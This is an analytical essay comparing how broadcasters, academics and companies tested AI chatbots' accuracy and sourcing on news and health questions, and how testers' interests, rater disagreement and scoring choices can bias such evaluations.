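| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues | Bridgman and Owen | Columbia Journalism Review (Tow Center) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Quality of a news answer on five criteria | Factual accuracy about the day's news | Knowledge of Canadian news, and credit for it | Identification of an article and its publisher |
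| Question type | Audience questions, with a request to use the broadcaster's sources | Questions about details in BBC articles | Questions based on headlines and articles | An excerpt to identify |
| Answer format | Free text | Five options, plus one day of free text | Free text | Headline, publisher, date and link |
| Model versions | Free ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash), Perplexity | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | With search: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast. Without: also flagship models | ChatGPT, Perplexity (free and Pro), Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok 2 and 3 |
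| Date of test | May–June 2025 | February 2026 (free text in April) | February 2026 | February 2025 |
| Scoring | Journalists rate each criterion, and one significant issue is enough to count | Right or wrong against the BBC article | Software matches names and links, and AI models judge the rest | Researchers check the article, publisher and link |

Much of the gap comes from what counts as a failure. The EBU's 45% covers all five criteria, and the figure for accuracy alone is 20%. Similarly, in a test by the company Forum AI, 90% of chatbot answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but just under 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

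The length of the answers matters too. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, whereas an answer in free text may contain a dozen. Suppose that an answer makes ten claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

A chatbot that scored 97% on single facts would then make a mistake in about a quarter of its full answers, although a journalist would not call every mistake significant.

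The closest comparison is between free-text answers judged only on accuracy, where the gap disappears. The broadcasters' raters found no significant accuracy problem in about 80% of answers, while the chatbots in the Stanford study were right about 70% of the time. However, the Stanford questions asked for more obscure details, and the AI models that marked the free-text answers counted "I could not find it" as wrong. The Stanford average also includes GPT-4o mini, which scored 16 points below GPT-5 on multiple choice. Differences that large between products make it impossible to say which team marked more strictly, but these results don't suggest that the broadcasters were unusually severe about facts.

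The choice of scorer affects what a test can measure. The Canadian audit cost about $252 in AI model fees and covered more than 21,000 answers, while the EBU needed 271 journalists to evaluate 2,709. Software can count links at almost no cost, but judging whether an answer is missing context is harder, and neither the Stanford team nor the McGill team tried to do it.

### One answer under four methods

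Suppose the Canadian broadcaster CBC reports that a bridge in a small Ontario town will stay closed for 14 months. Someone asks an assistant how long the closure will last. It correctly answers "14 months" but credits the *Toronto Star* and links to a *Star* article about the bridge that doesn't mention how long the work will take.

This answer would get full marks for accuracy under the Stanford method. The researchers would record the link for their analysis of citations, but it would not affect the accuracy score.

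A journalist in the broadcasters' study would find the answer about the bridge accurate but would mark down its sourcing, because the linked page does not support the claim. How severely to mark it down is debatable. The EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. A strict rater might say the answer meets that definition because it misleads readers about who did the reporting and leaves them unable to check it. A lenient rater might choose "some issues", since readers would at least know when they could cross the bridge. Under the strict rating, the answer would count toward the 45% with a significant issue, which also includes answers that named the wrong pope.

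The Canadian audit would count the same answer as linking to a Canadian news site and naming a Canadian source. This would raise both the 52% and the 28%, even though the answer credited the wrong newspaper. The answer would fail only a narrower check of whether it named the outlet that published the original article. When questions did not mention an outlet, between 1% and 16% of answers passed that check, depending on the model.

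The Tow Center would not have asked about the closure. In the nearest equivalent, its researchers would give a tool an excerpt from the CBC article. If the tool gave the right headline but named the *Star* as publisher and linked to the *Star*'s website, they would label the answer "Partially Incorrect".

The Stanford test does not measure whether an AI assistant credits the right newspaper, so a company could eliminate errors of this kind without improving its Stanford score, or the reverse. Studies that measure other things would add further findings. For example, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examines which sources ten AI systems make visible to people in Hungary.

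### What the comparison can say about bias

The testers closest to the press published the worst headline figures, and the team with ties to AI companies published the best. The differences in study design are large enough to produce this pattern even if everyone marked fairly, but a tester's interests can also influence the design. For example, broadcasters have a commercial reason to care about attribution, and sourcing faults added a lot to their 45% headline figure.

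Testers with different interests agree on some findings. Gemini had the fewest significant issues with general accuracy in the EBU study and ChatGPT had the most. In the Stanford study, Gemini 3 Flash came first and GPT-5 came last among the five newer models. The versions had changed between the studies, so the agreement only modestly supports the journalists' judgments about facts.

The results on sourcing are more mixed. The Tow Center and the Canadian researchers found serious problems without any instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material, so that instruction can't be the whole cause. But Gemini, which had often named a broadcaster without a link, linked to Canadian news sites in 69% of its answers in the Canadian audit, more than any rival, and named a Canadian source in only 2%. This reversal fits the EBU's suspicion that the instruction caused Gemini's earlier fault. However,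 the audit used a newer model and reached it through a programming interface instead of the public app, so the difference may also be due to changes in the product.

The outside tests make it very unlikely that the broadcasters made a trivial problem look serious. But they can't reveal a smaller bias in the marking, because the Stanford, McGill and Columbia teams didn't mark the answers the broadcasters marked. If journalists were somewhat more likely than other people to call a borderline fault significant, the 45% would be too high. To detect such a bias, raters with no stake in journalism would have to mark a sample of the same answers against the same criteria.

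## What do practitioners of a field see that outside testers miss?

A practitioner can know three things that an outside tester often doesn't: where a claim came from, what the field counts as a serious fault, and what happens to people when a fault gets through.

Gemini took a satirical Radio France segment seriously. An outside tester who followed the link could have found the words Gemini relied on and marked the answer correct, but staff at Radio France would have known that the segment was a joke.

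A field's standards can be hard for an outsider to guess. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI answers about politics, with rules that came from senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. Those rules allow a chatbot to argue a position on request. A layperson looking for political bias might mark down a one-sided essay in favor of a wealth tax, even though the user had asked for one.

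Practitioners can also foresee the harm an error might do. A fact-checker would record Gemini's error about the NHS's advice on vaping as one wrong attribution, while a doctor would also think of the smoker who drops a method of quitting that might have worked. An editor knows which misquotation will bring a complaint, and a lawyer testing a legal research tool knows which invented precedent could lose a case.

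Experienced editors and doctors know their field's standards and the usual consequences of error wherever they work, so an affected institution has a clear advantage over them only in knowing the source material.

### How NewsBench turned editorial judgment into rules

Forum AI, the company that built NewsBench, began by interviewing senior practitioners about how they judge political information. It then wrote guidelines for judging whether an answer cites good sources, makes true claims, and is neutral. Specialists, such as an investigative journalist who had covered one beat for decades, used the guidelines to label about 2,500 items, and senior practitioners settled the disagreements. Because human experts cost too much to mark every answer, the company now uses several AI models, whose instructions it adjusted until their verdicts came close to the experts' labels.

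The researchers measured how well the experts agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Experts sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Their agreement was measured by alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.74 under the first guidelines and 0.82 under the revised ones, so disagreement fell from 26% to 18% of the chance level. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but two experts who had not helped to develop the guidelines then reached 0.83 on about 150 new citations, so the written rules must have captured most of the judgment needed.

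Some of what looks like professional instinct is evidently an unwritten rule, which outsiders can apply once someone writes it down. But agreement among raters doesn't make the rule right. NewsBench marks down state-controlled media, and its guidelines put Al Jazeera in that group with Russia's RT but exempt the BBC and NPR as editorially independent. Two raters who follow the guidelines will agree about Al Jazeera even if other journalists would reject the rule.

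The table shows agreement on new items. F1 measures how closely the AI judge matched the experts' final labels, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Judgment | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control of the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Truth of a claim | 0.39 | 0.75 |

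Experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts, perhaps because the neutrality guidelines were a flowchart with named rules and examples, while fact-checkers had to decide for themselves how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could know the same facts and still disagree about how many states count as "most".

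The experts also agreed more often than an alpha of 0.39 suggests. About 20% of the test claims were false, so two raters guessing in those proportions would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. The experts disagreed on roughly 20%.

Forum AI aims for an alpha of at least 0.67 (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*), but it ranks chatbots on factuality without having reached that target. In May 2026 the AI judge found no false claims in 91% of ChatGPT's answers, 75% of Gemini's, 59% of Claude's and 57% of Grok's. The judge ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.5, so the judge may have missed some mistakes that it shares with ChatGPT. Claude's answers had more chances to fail because they contained more claims (17 on average, against ChatGPT's 14), but this explains little of the gap, since the judge rejected 4.3% of Claude's claims and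 0.85% of ChatGPT's.

Forum AI also tried to measure what the experts had added. Goldfarb and colleagues gave two AI coding agents a short task description and some examples, and asked them to devise their own ways to rate sources. On a scale like alpha's, the agents' agreement with experts about which sources were bad was 0.03 and 0.30, against 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. The comparison favours the guided judge, because the experts' definition of a bad source determined the right answers and the agents never saw it. The result is good evidence that outsiders can't easily guess a profession's standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is the best one. Goldfarb and colleagues leave open whether another equally qualified panel would have set different targets.

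### Why journalists found a shared test hard to build

NewsBench tests only how AI answers questions about politics, but journalists also use AI for many tasks inside newsrooms. In 2025, researchers at Northwestern University held a one-day workshop on what a shared test for journalism would require. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 23 participants included reporters, editors, engineers, managers and academics. In small groups, they worked through six uses of AI, from summarising to fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency.

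Participants struggled to turn judgments about particular stories into general measures. A summary for readers should be engaging and the right length, while a summary for a reporter should above all be unbiased and show where each point came from. Some participants would accept lower accuracy from an internal tool than from a public one. Their values also conflicted, since publishing faster leaves less time for checking. Several groups asked who counts as an expert, because editors, lawyers and readers might judge the same output differently.

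Participants preferred to test AI on their own newsrooms' material, which reflects their real work. But they feared that AI companies would train models on anything they published, which would give the models the answers in advance. When later asked for such material, some organisations offered to share it for research, but none would let the researchers publish it. Newsrooms also lacked the staff time to prepare it.

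Some participants still wanted a standard benchmark, partly to put pressure on AI developers. Many others preferred a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom write its own tests, and the researchers built a prototype. Its three worked examples, which newsrooms can copy and adapt, cover extracting information from documents.

CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes two tests of GPT-5 on photographs that make a good case for testing the exact task. The model was slightly better than before at establishing who took a photo, when and where. But Bellingcat, an investigative group, found it much worse than an earlier OpenAI model at geolocation (working out a photo's location from what it shows). CJR recommends that newsrooms design "fail tests" for the tasks that matter most to them.

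The broadcasters in the EBU study avoided much of this difficulty because they judged AI systems on a single task, answering the public's questions about the news. Professionals can share standards more easily when the test is that narrow.

### HealthBench: physicians' criteria in a developer's test

Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a test of how AI models handle conversations about health, but OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI developed its 5,000 conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for misleading or inaccurate content. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

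The points let physicians account for consequences, because a missed emergency can do more harm than a clumsy explanation. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians did not clearly justify their weights or tie them to medical evidence. An average can also hide dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower and that models remained unreliable in emergencies.

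Physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians and found that they split on 22.5% of cases. They judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so alpha would be roughly

1 − 0.225 ÷ (2 × 0.77 × 0.23) ≈ 0.36,

which is close to the 0.39 that NewsBench's experts reached on facts. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, probably because it used a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts more weight.

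Differences in how harsh or lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is reassuring about individual raters, but comparing physicians with one another can't reveal a bias they all share.

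Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13% of cases where medicine has no settled answer and 13% of cases with no uncertainty. Testers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing fuller scenarios, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

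Narrow criteria may help too. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) examines whether rankings of an AI system, a rival system and human doctors held steady when different actors played the same patient. The rankings were fairly stable when based on ratings of specific actions, such as taking a history or spotting warning signs, but not when based on broad ratings of whether the doctor explained things clearly. However, physicians still disagreed when applying the HealthBench criteria, which were already quite specific, so better wording can solve only part of the problem.

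When physicians often disagree with one another, an AI grader can match them without being especially good. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with physicians on 3,000 HealthBench judgments. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians, measured by F1, was 0.707, while physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. GPT-4.1 was about as reliable as another physician, but both often disagreed with the reference physician.

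HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI gave it its own section in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, and in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October. Outside researchers also use it. In November, *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) reported that a new system, VerClin, scored 50.4% on the 1,000 hardest conversations, up from 45.7% for a simpler system. The paper notes that this average hides individual cases in which VerClin did worse.

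### Cochrane's test of tools for its own work

Cochrane, an international network, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the research on a medical question using fixed methods. According to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis*, a growing number of studies examine whether AI can reproduce parts of a Cochrane review in much less time. AI could help Cochrane's authors or compete with them, so Cochrane has a stake in both good and bad results.

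Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. It plans to use them in about 15 review updates and compare the results with those of its traditional method, in which two people do the work. The study will measure effectiveness, efficiency and usability, and its organisers can add or drop tools as the technology changes. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the design in August in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, and Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

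The field had no agreed standard for how good a tool must be, so Cochrane based its thresholds partly on a survey of people who produce or use systematic reviews and partly on expert advice. In guidance on its website, Cochrane accepts AI agents for searching the literature when an author is first exploring a subject, but rules them out for the formal search on which a review depends. An outsider might test both searches the same way, even though only the formal one has to find every relevant study.

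Cochrane's control doesn't remove all conflicts of interest. Gerald Gartlehner, who leads the study, discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, an institute he belongs to, has held a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He reports no personal ties to either developer. Cochrane also paid both developers a small sum to take part so that it could hold them to a contract, and it says that selecting the tools isn't an endorsement.

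### When professional standards mislead

Practitioners can mistake their own habits for quality. Participants in the journalism workshop noted that newsrooms and individual reporters write summaries in different styles, so one editor may mark down a summary that another would print. These differences could partly explain the wide spread between broadcasters' ratings in the EBU study. Cochrane's study faces a related risk. If a tool found a relevant study that both human reviewers had missed, a simple comparison with their work would count it as an error. Someone would have to check each disagreement and decide whether the tool or the reviewers were right.

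Experts can also be wrong by their own field's standards. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a related test, with clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) but contradicted 28, so a model could lose points on those 28 for following the guideline. Matching a guideline also doesn't prove that patients would recover, because recovery depends on what they do with the advice and how the treatment works for them.

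Professionals and the public may also have different priorities. A missing link is a serious fault to a publisher but matters little to someone who only wanted the pope's name. Some workshop participants thought accuracy might matter less to people who look for local news on social media. These differences don't make inaccurate answers acceptable, but they mean that journalists' marks can't measure how much a fault harms readers. A tester would have to study readers to learn that, for example by checking what they believe or do after seeing an answer.

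Test conditions can also differ from real use. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a test in which a chatbot seemed to underestimate how urgently patients needed care. When researchers reran the test and let the chatbot ask follow-up questions, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. A good doctor would often do the same, so a test that forbids questions can penalise the right behaviour.

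### Does the institution have to run the test?

Experts can contribute a great deal to a test that someone else runs. Physicians wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, but people without medical training can use them. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a paper by researchers without clinical expertise, used 41,180 of these criteria, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, to assess the AI summaries above Google's search results. Outsiders can therefore apply OpenAI's criteria to a rival's product, and they can check the criteria for mistakes because OpenAI published them.

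But people who only write criteria or mark answers usually don't choose the products or decide which results to publicise. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that the free default version of ChatGPT performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The company decides when to cite such evaluations, even though much of their authority comes from physicians' work.

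How much control an institution needs over a test depends on the knowledge the test requires. Standards can be written down, as NewsBench and HealthBench show. Knowledge of sources is harder to hand over because it is held in archives and in the memories of staff. An outsider choosing the questions may not know which satirical programme, or which old page that is still online, is likely to mislead an assistant. Knowledge of consequences is often recorded in complaint files and incident reports, which an institution may be unwilling to share. An institution with this kind of knowledge should help choose the questions and define a serious fault, but someone else can collect the answers, hide the products' names and add up the marks.

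## Does a stake in the result distort the evaluation?

An institution that helps choose the questions and decide what counts as a serious fault brings its interests into the test along with its knowledge. Those interests can affect the result even if the institution doesn't cheat. Every evaluation involves choices that honest people could make either way, and a tester who slightly favors the same side each time can reach a very different result from a neutral tester.

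### Where a stake can enter

Medicine has the longest record of research on this problem. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a review of company-funded studies listed the points at which a sponsor can influence the outcome: framing the question, designing and conducting the study, analysing the data, choosing which results to report, and putting "spin" on the conclusions. An affected institution that tests an AI assistant has much the same opportunities.

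The mix of questions can change the error rate a lot, as the gap between the World Cup and trade war questions showed. The choice of criteria matters too. The EBU's criterion on editorialisation is very important to a broadcaster with a reputation for impartiality, but probably less important to someone who wants to know how tariffs work.

Raters also have to decide when a fault is significant rather than minor. In the EBU study, they found significant problems with general accuracy in 464 of the 2,709 core answers, and "some issues" in another 840. If slightly stricter raters had judged the issues in one in ten of those 840 answers to be significant, the rate of significant problems would have risen from 17% to 20% without any change in the assistants.

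Even a careful rater could be unsure about some cases. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience". RTVE objected that its article had suggested he lacked "preparation", and called this "a very relevant nuance", though other readers might see the two words as the same criticism. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps" against climate change, because readers might think "positive" came from NOS and doubt its neutrality. Both objections are reasonable, but a rater with no reputation to protect might have accepted the phrases. Raters could choose "don't know", but they did so for only 41 answers when rating general accuracy.

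After the marking, the EBU had to choose a headline for its results. Its press release paired its largest figure, 45%, with the word "misrepresent", but that word fits the 15% figure for distorted broadcaster content much better.

The decision to publish can make the published error rate misleading even if every tester marks every answer correctly. Suppose that 20 newsrooms each test an assistant on 100 answers, and that the true error rate is 20%. Chance will typically move each result by about four points. If only the five newsrooms with the worst results think them worth a story, the average published error rate will be about 25%.

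### An experiment on expert witnesses

The best evidence on whether a stake actually affects ratings comes from an experiment by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for judging how dangerous a sex offender is. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score case files for a fee.

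According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 of the 118 experts who signed up returned, and each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. All of them then scored the same three main files, and some scored a fourth. Only four guessed that the legal case was made up.

One tool was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies on clinical judgment. On each of the three main files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, an effect that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the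 time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, although the tool's published reliability implied that this should happen less than 3% of the time. Ordinary disagreement probably explains some of the excess. A gap of three points and an effect size of 0.85 imply that scores on the same side had a standard deviation of about 3 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3.5 points. With that much variation, roughly 11% of pairings would show a gap of more than six points in the prosecution's favour even without allegiance. On this rough estimate, allegiance more than doubled the number of these large gaps, which is much less than the tenfold increase suggested by the published reliability.

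Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the difference can't be due to prosecutors hiring harsher experts. Neither experience nor attitudes towards sex offenders predicted which experts would favor their assigned side, and Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert did. When the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants tended to name people unlike themselves, with public employees blaming private practitioners and older experts blaming younger ones. A rater's sincere belief that they were fair is therefore weak evidence that they were.

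The effect was smaller on the other tool, the more standardised Static-99. Similarly, journalists' judgments are probably less open to bias when they check a quote against its source than when they decide whether an answer lacks context.

Later experiments have not always found the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, although the study was smaller than planned and could have missed a modest difference. However, those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's account. Half the participants used a structured method that made them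 compare rival explanations in a grid, but it did not reduce this difference. In the EBU study, a similar tendency might affect the examples and comments that broadcasters selected more than the marks they gave.

The journalists in the EBU study had no lawyer urging them on, and no single mark could win a case. But some had presumably worked for their broadcaster for years, whereas Murrie's experts had known their supposed client for 15 minutes. Murrie's experiment makes it plausible that the journalists' marking was biased, but it doesn't show how large any bias would be.

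People also choose their side before anyone hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about work on death penalty cases. Strong opponents of the penalty were more willing to work for the defence, but also more likely to refuse such cases. Journalism may attract people who care unusually strongly about attribution. If so, hiring freelance journalists instead of a broadcaster's own staff would remove the employer's influence but not the shared outlook.

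### Company-funded drug trials

In drug research, the people with a stake often control the whole study, not only the ratings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

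Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did.

The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they more often had satisfactory blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak rival in an otherwise sound trial. But companies may also sponsor products they have good reason to expect will work, which would produce some of the same pattern without bias. Comparing sponsored studies with others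 can't separate these explanations as cleanly as Murrie's experiment could.

Sponsored studies also drew conclusions that agreed less well with their own results. In an extreme case, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled experiments on animals. The sponsored experiments measured smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 (95%) reached conclusions that favoured the drug, against 21 of 28 (75%) of the others. With so few experiments, that gap could be chance. Still, the pattern resembles the EBU's choice of a headline that went beyond its careful measurements.

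More recent trials show a similar association. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are probably more successful than most, which may help explain why both figures are so high.

An AI developer resembles a drug company testing its own product more closely than a broadcaster does, because the developer also wants its product to pass. Broadcasters mostly have the opposite interest. But the finding that a study can use sound procedures and still favour its sponsor still applies to them, so the EBU's precautions alone can't show that its results are unbiased.

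### Researchers who believe in a therapy

Public broadcasters might reply that they don't stand to profit from a bad result the way a drug company does from a good one. But in psychotherapy trials, researchers' beliefs seem to matter even when no company is involved. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes this "allegiance" as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and practices, not a deliberate attempt to skew results.

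*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and the results of their trials. Allegiance was thus associated with about 7% of the variation in results (the square of the correlation). The size of the correlation also varied with the reviewers' own commitment to the idea of allegiance bias.

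In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether researchers' allegiance to a therapy predicts results only because researchers prefer therapies that work better. They used 29 comparisons between trauma therapies that are about equally effective. Allegiance should have predicted nothing in these comparisons if it only reflected a therapy's real merits, but it explained 12% of the variance.

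*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials and counted researchers as allegiant if they had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. The therapies' effects, measured as odds ratios, were 1.31 times as large in trials with allegiant researchers. However, the difference was reversed in 12 of the 30 groups of trials, and allegiance had no clear effect in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy. It also had no clear effect where researchers had checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended (a ratio of 0.99, against 1.54 where they had not). This suggests that such checks help, but the two estimates are too imprecise to prove it.

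Only part of this effect could occur in a test of chatbots. An enthusiastic researcher may improve the treatment itself by training therapists better. A sceptical journalist can't make ChatGPT write a worse answer once the prompt is fixed, but the people who write the prompt and choose the questions can.

### How well the broadcasters guarded against bias

The EBU used ordinary audience questions and hid the assistants' names. It also gave raters written and video briefings, definitions of each criterion, and examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". The criteria did not penalise an assistant for using other publishers' material.

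Hiding the names protects against favouring one AI company over another, provided that raters can't recognise the products. Some may have recognised them, since broadcasters noticed Copilot's short answers and Gemini's erratic formatting. More importantly, every answer came from an AI assistant, so hiding the names did not protect against a general hostility to AI. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make similar errors, but it included no human-written answers, so it is impossible to know whether the journalists would have marked a colleague's summary as severely.

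All 271 raters worked for the broadcasters whose content was at issue, and the methodology appendix gives no figure for inter-rater agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha. Without one, readers can't tell how much the 45% would have changed with another panel of journalists, let alone a panel of non-journalists.

Project teams at each broadcaster then rechecked every answer that a rater had marked as having a significant issue, to confirm that the evidence was clear and the category correct. This recheck removes false alarms but doesn't find issues that raters missed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have a significant issue. If raters miss 10% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the other 600, they flag 360 + 60 = 420 answers. A perfect recheck removes the 60 false alarms and leaves 360, which is 40 fewer than the true number.

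If this check worked, it lowered the published rate, which was against the broadcasters' interest. The teams also checked how raters had logged sourcing problems and compared similar cases, which may have caught some of the problems that raters missed. But the people who rechecked the marks worked for the same organisations as the raters. If they shared the raters' idea of what counts as serious, they would have confirmed a harsh mark instead of correcting it.

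The report also asks for things that would benefit the broadcasters, including greater control over their content and regulators' attention to how prominently AI assistants show trusted public service news. DW's announcement of the EBU study included a call for political regulation and a European AI system. These requests don't make the ratings wrong, but they give the broadcasters a reason to prefer an alarming number. The headline most clearly matches their interest, although press offices with no stake in AI also like large numbers.

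If the broadcasters' stake inflated their results by the same factor as in the Cochrane review, 1.27, the 45% would fall to about 35%, and the 20% for accuracy to about 16%. The factor may differ for chatbots, but a bias of that size would still leave a serious problem.

### Why results differed so much between broadcasters

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each set contained about 120 answers. If every set had the same true rate of 45%, the standard error of each result would be

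√(0.45 × 0.55 / 120) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. With 23 sets, chance would typically put the lowest and highest about two standard errors from the average, at 36% and 54%. The actual extremes are more than four standard errors away. Answers to the same question are not fully independent, but even if that doubled the variance, the lowest and highest results would still be about 3.0 and 3.4 standard errors out.

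The table applies the same calculation to each criterion, using the smaller number of relevant answers for quotes and editorialisation.

| Significant issue with | Overall | Lowest to highest broadcaster | Rough range expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 26–67% | 36–54% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8–40% | 13–27% |
| Direct quotes alone | 12% | 2–25% | 2–22% |
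| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% | 23–39% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% | 2–10% |
| Editorialisation | 6% | 2–15% | 1–11% |
| Context | 14% | 4–24% | 8–20% |

The results only partly fit the idea that some panels were stricter than others wherever they had more discretion. Broadcasters differed on direct quotes, which take little discretion to check, by little more than chance would produce. But the range for context, which takes a lot of discretion to judge, was only moderately wider than chance, and sourcing varied a lot even though software can detect a missing link.

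Some of the variation must reflect real differences between the answers, because the assistants were less likely to leave out links altogether when they answered in English, and a rater's strictness can't affect whether an answer contains links. The Georgian broadcaster GPB found that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when it asked for its own material. The EBU also lists a broadcaster's web presence and the technical set-up of its site as possible causes, and accepts that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed.

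Comparing broadcasters that worked in the same language would help separate these causes. Three worked in German, three in French and four in English, so a large gap between ARD and ZDF, for example, would be hard to attribute to the assistants' German. The EBU published the range but not each broadcaster's rate. Even those rates could show only whether some broadcasters were stricter than others, and would miss any harshness that all 22 shared.

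### Results that did not suit the testers

The BBC reported that the share of AI answers with significant issues in its evaluations had fallen from 51% to 37%. It would have had little reason to do so if the broadcasters' interests had controlled what they published. The foreword to the EBU report puts this improvement first among its findings and warns readers not to compare the 45% for all broadcasters directly with the BBC's earlier 51%. The fall can help a campaigner by suggesting that pressure works, but it also gives AI companies an easy reply.

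NPR's propaganda test with NewsGuard produced a result even more favourable to chatbots (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*). NewsGuard's researchers wrote the 30 questions, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Every chatbot caught the mistake in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled.

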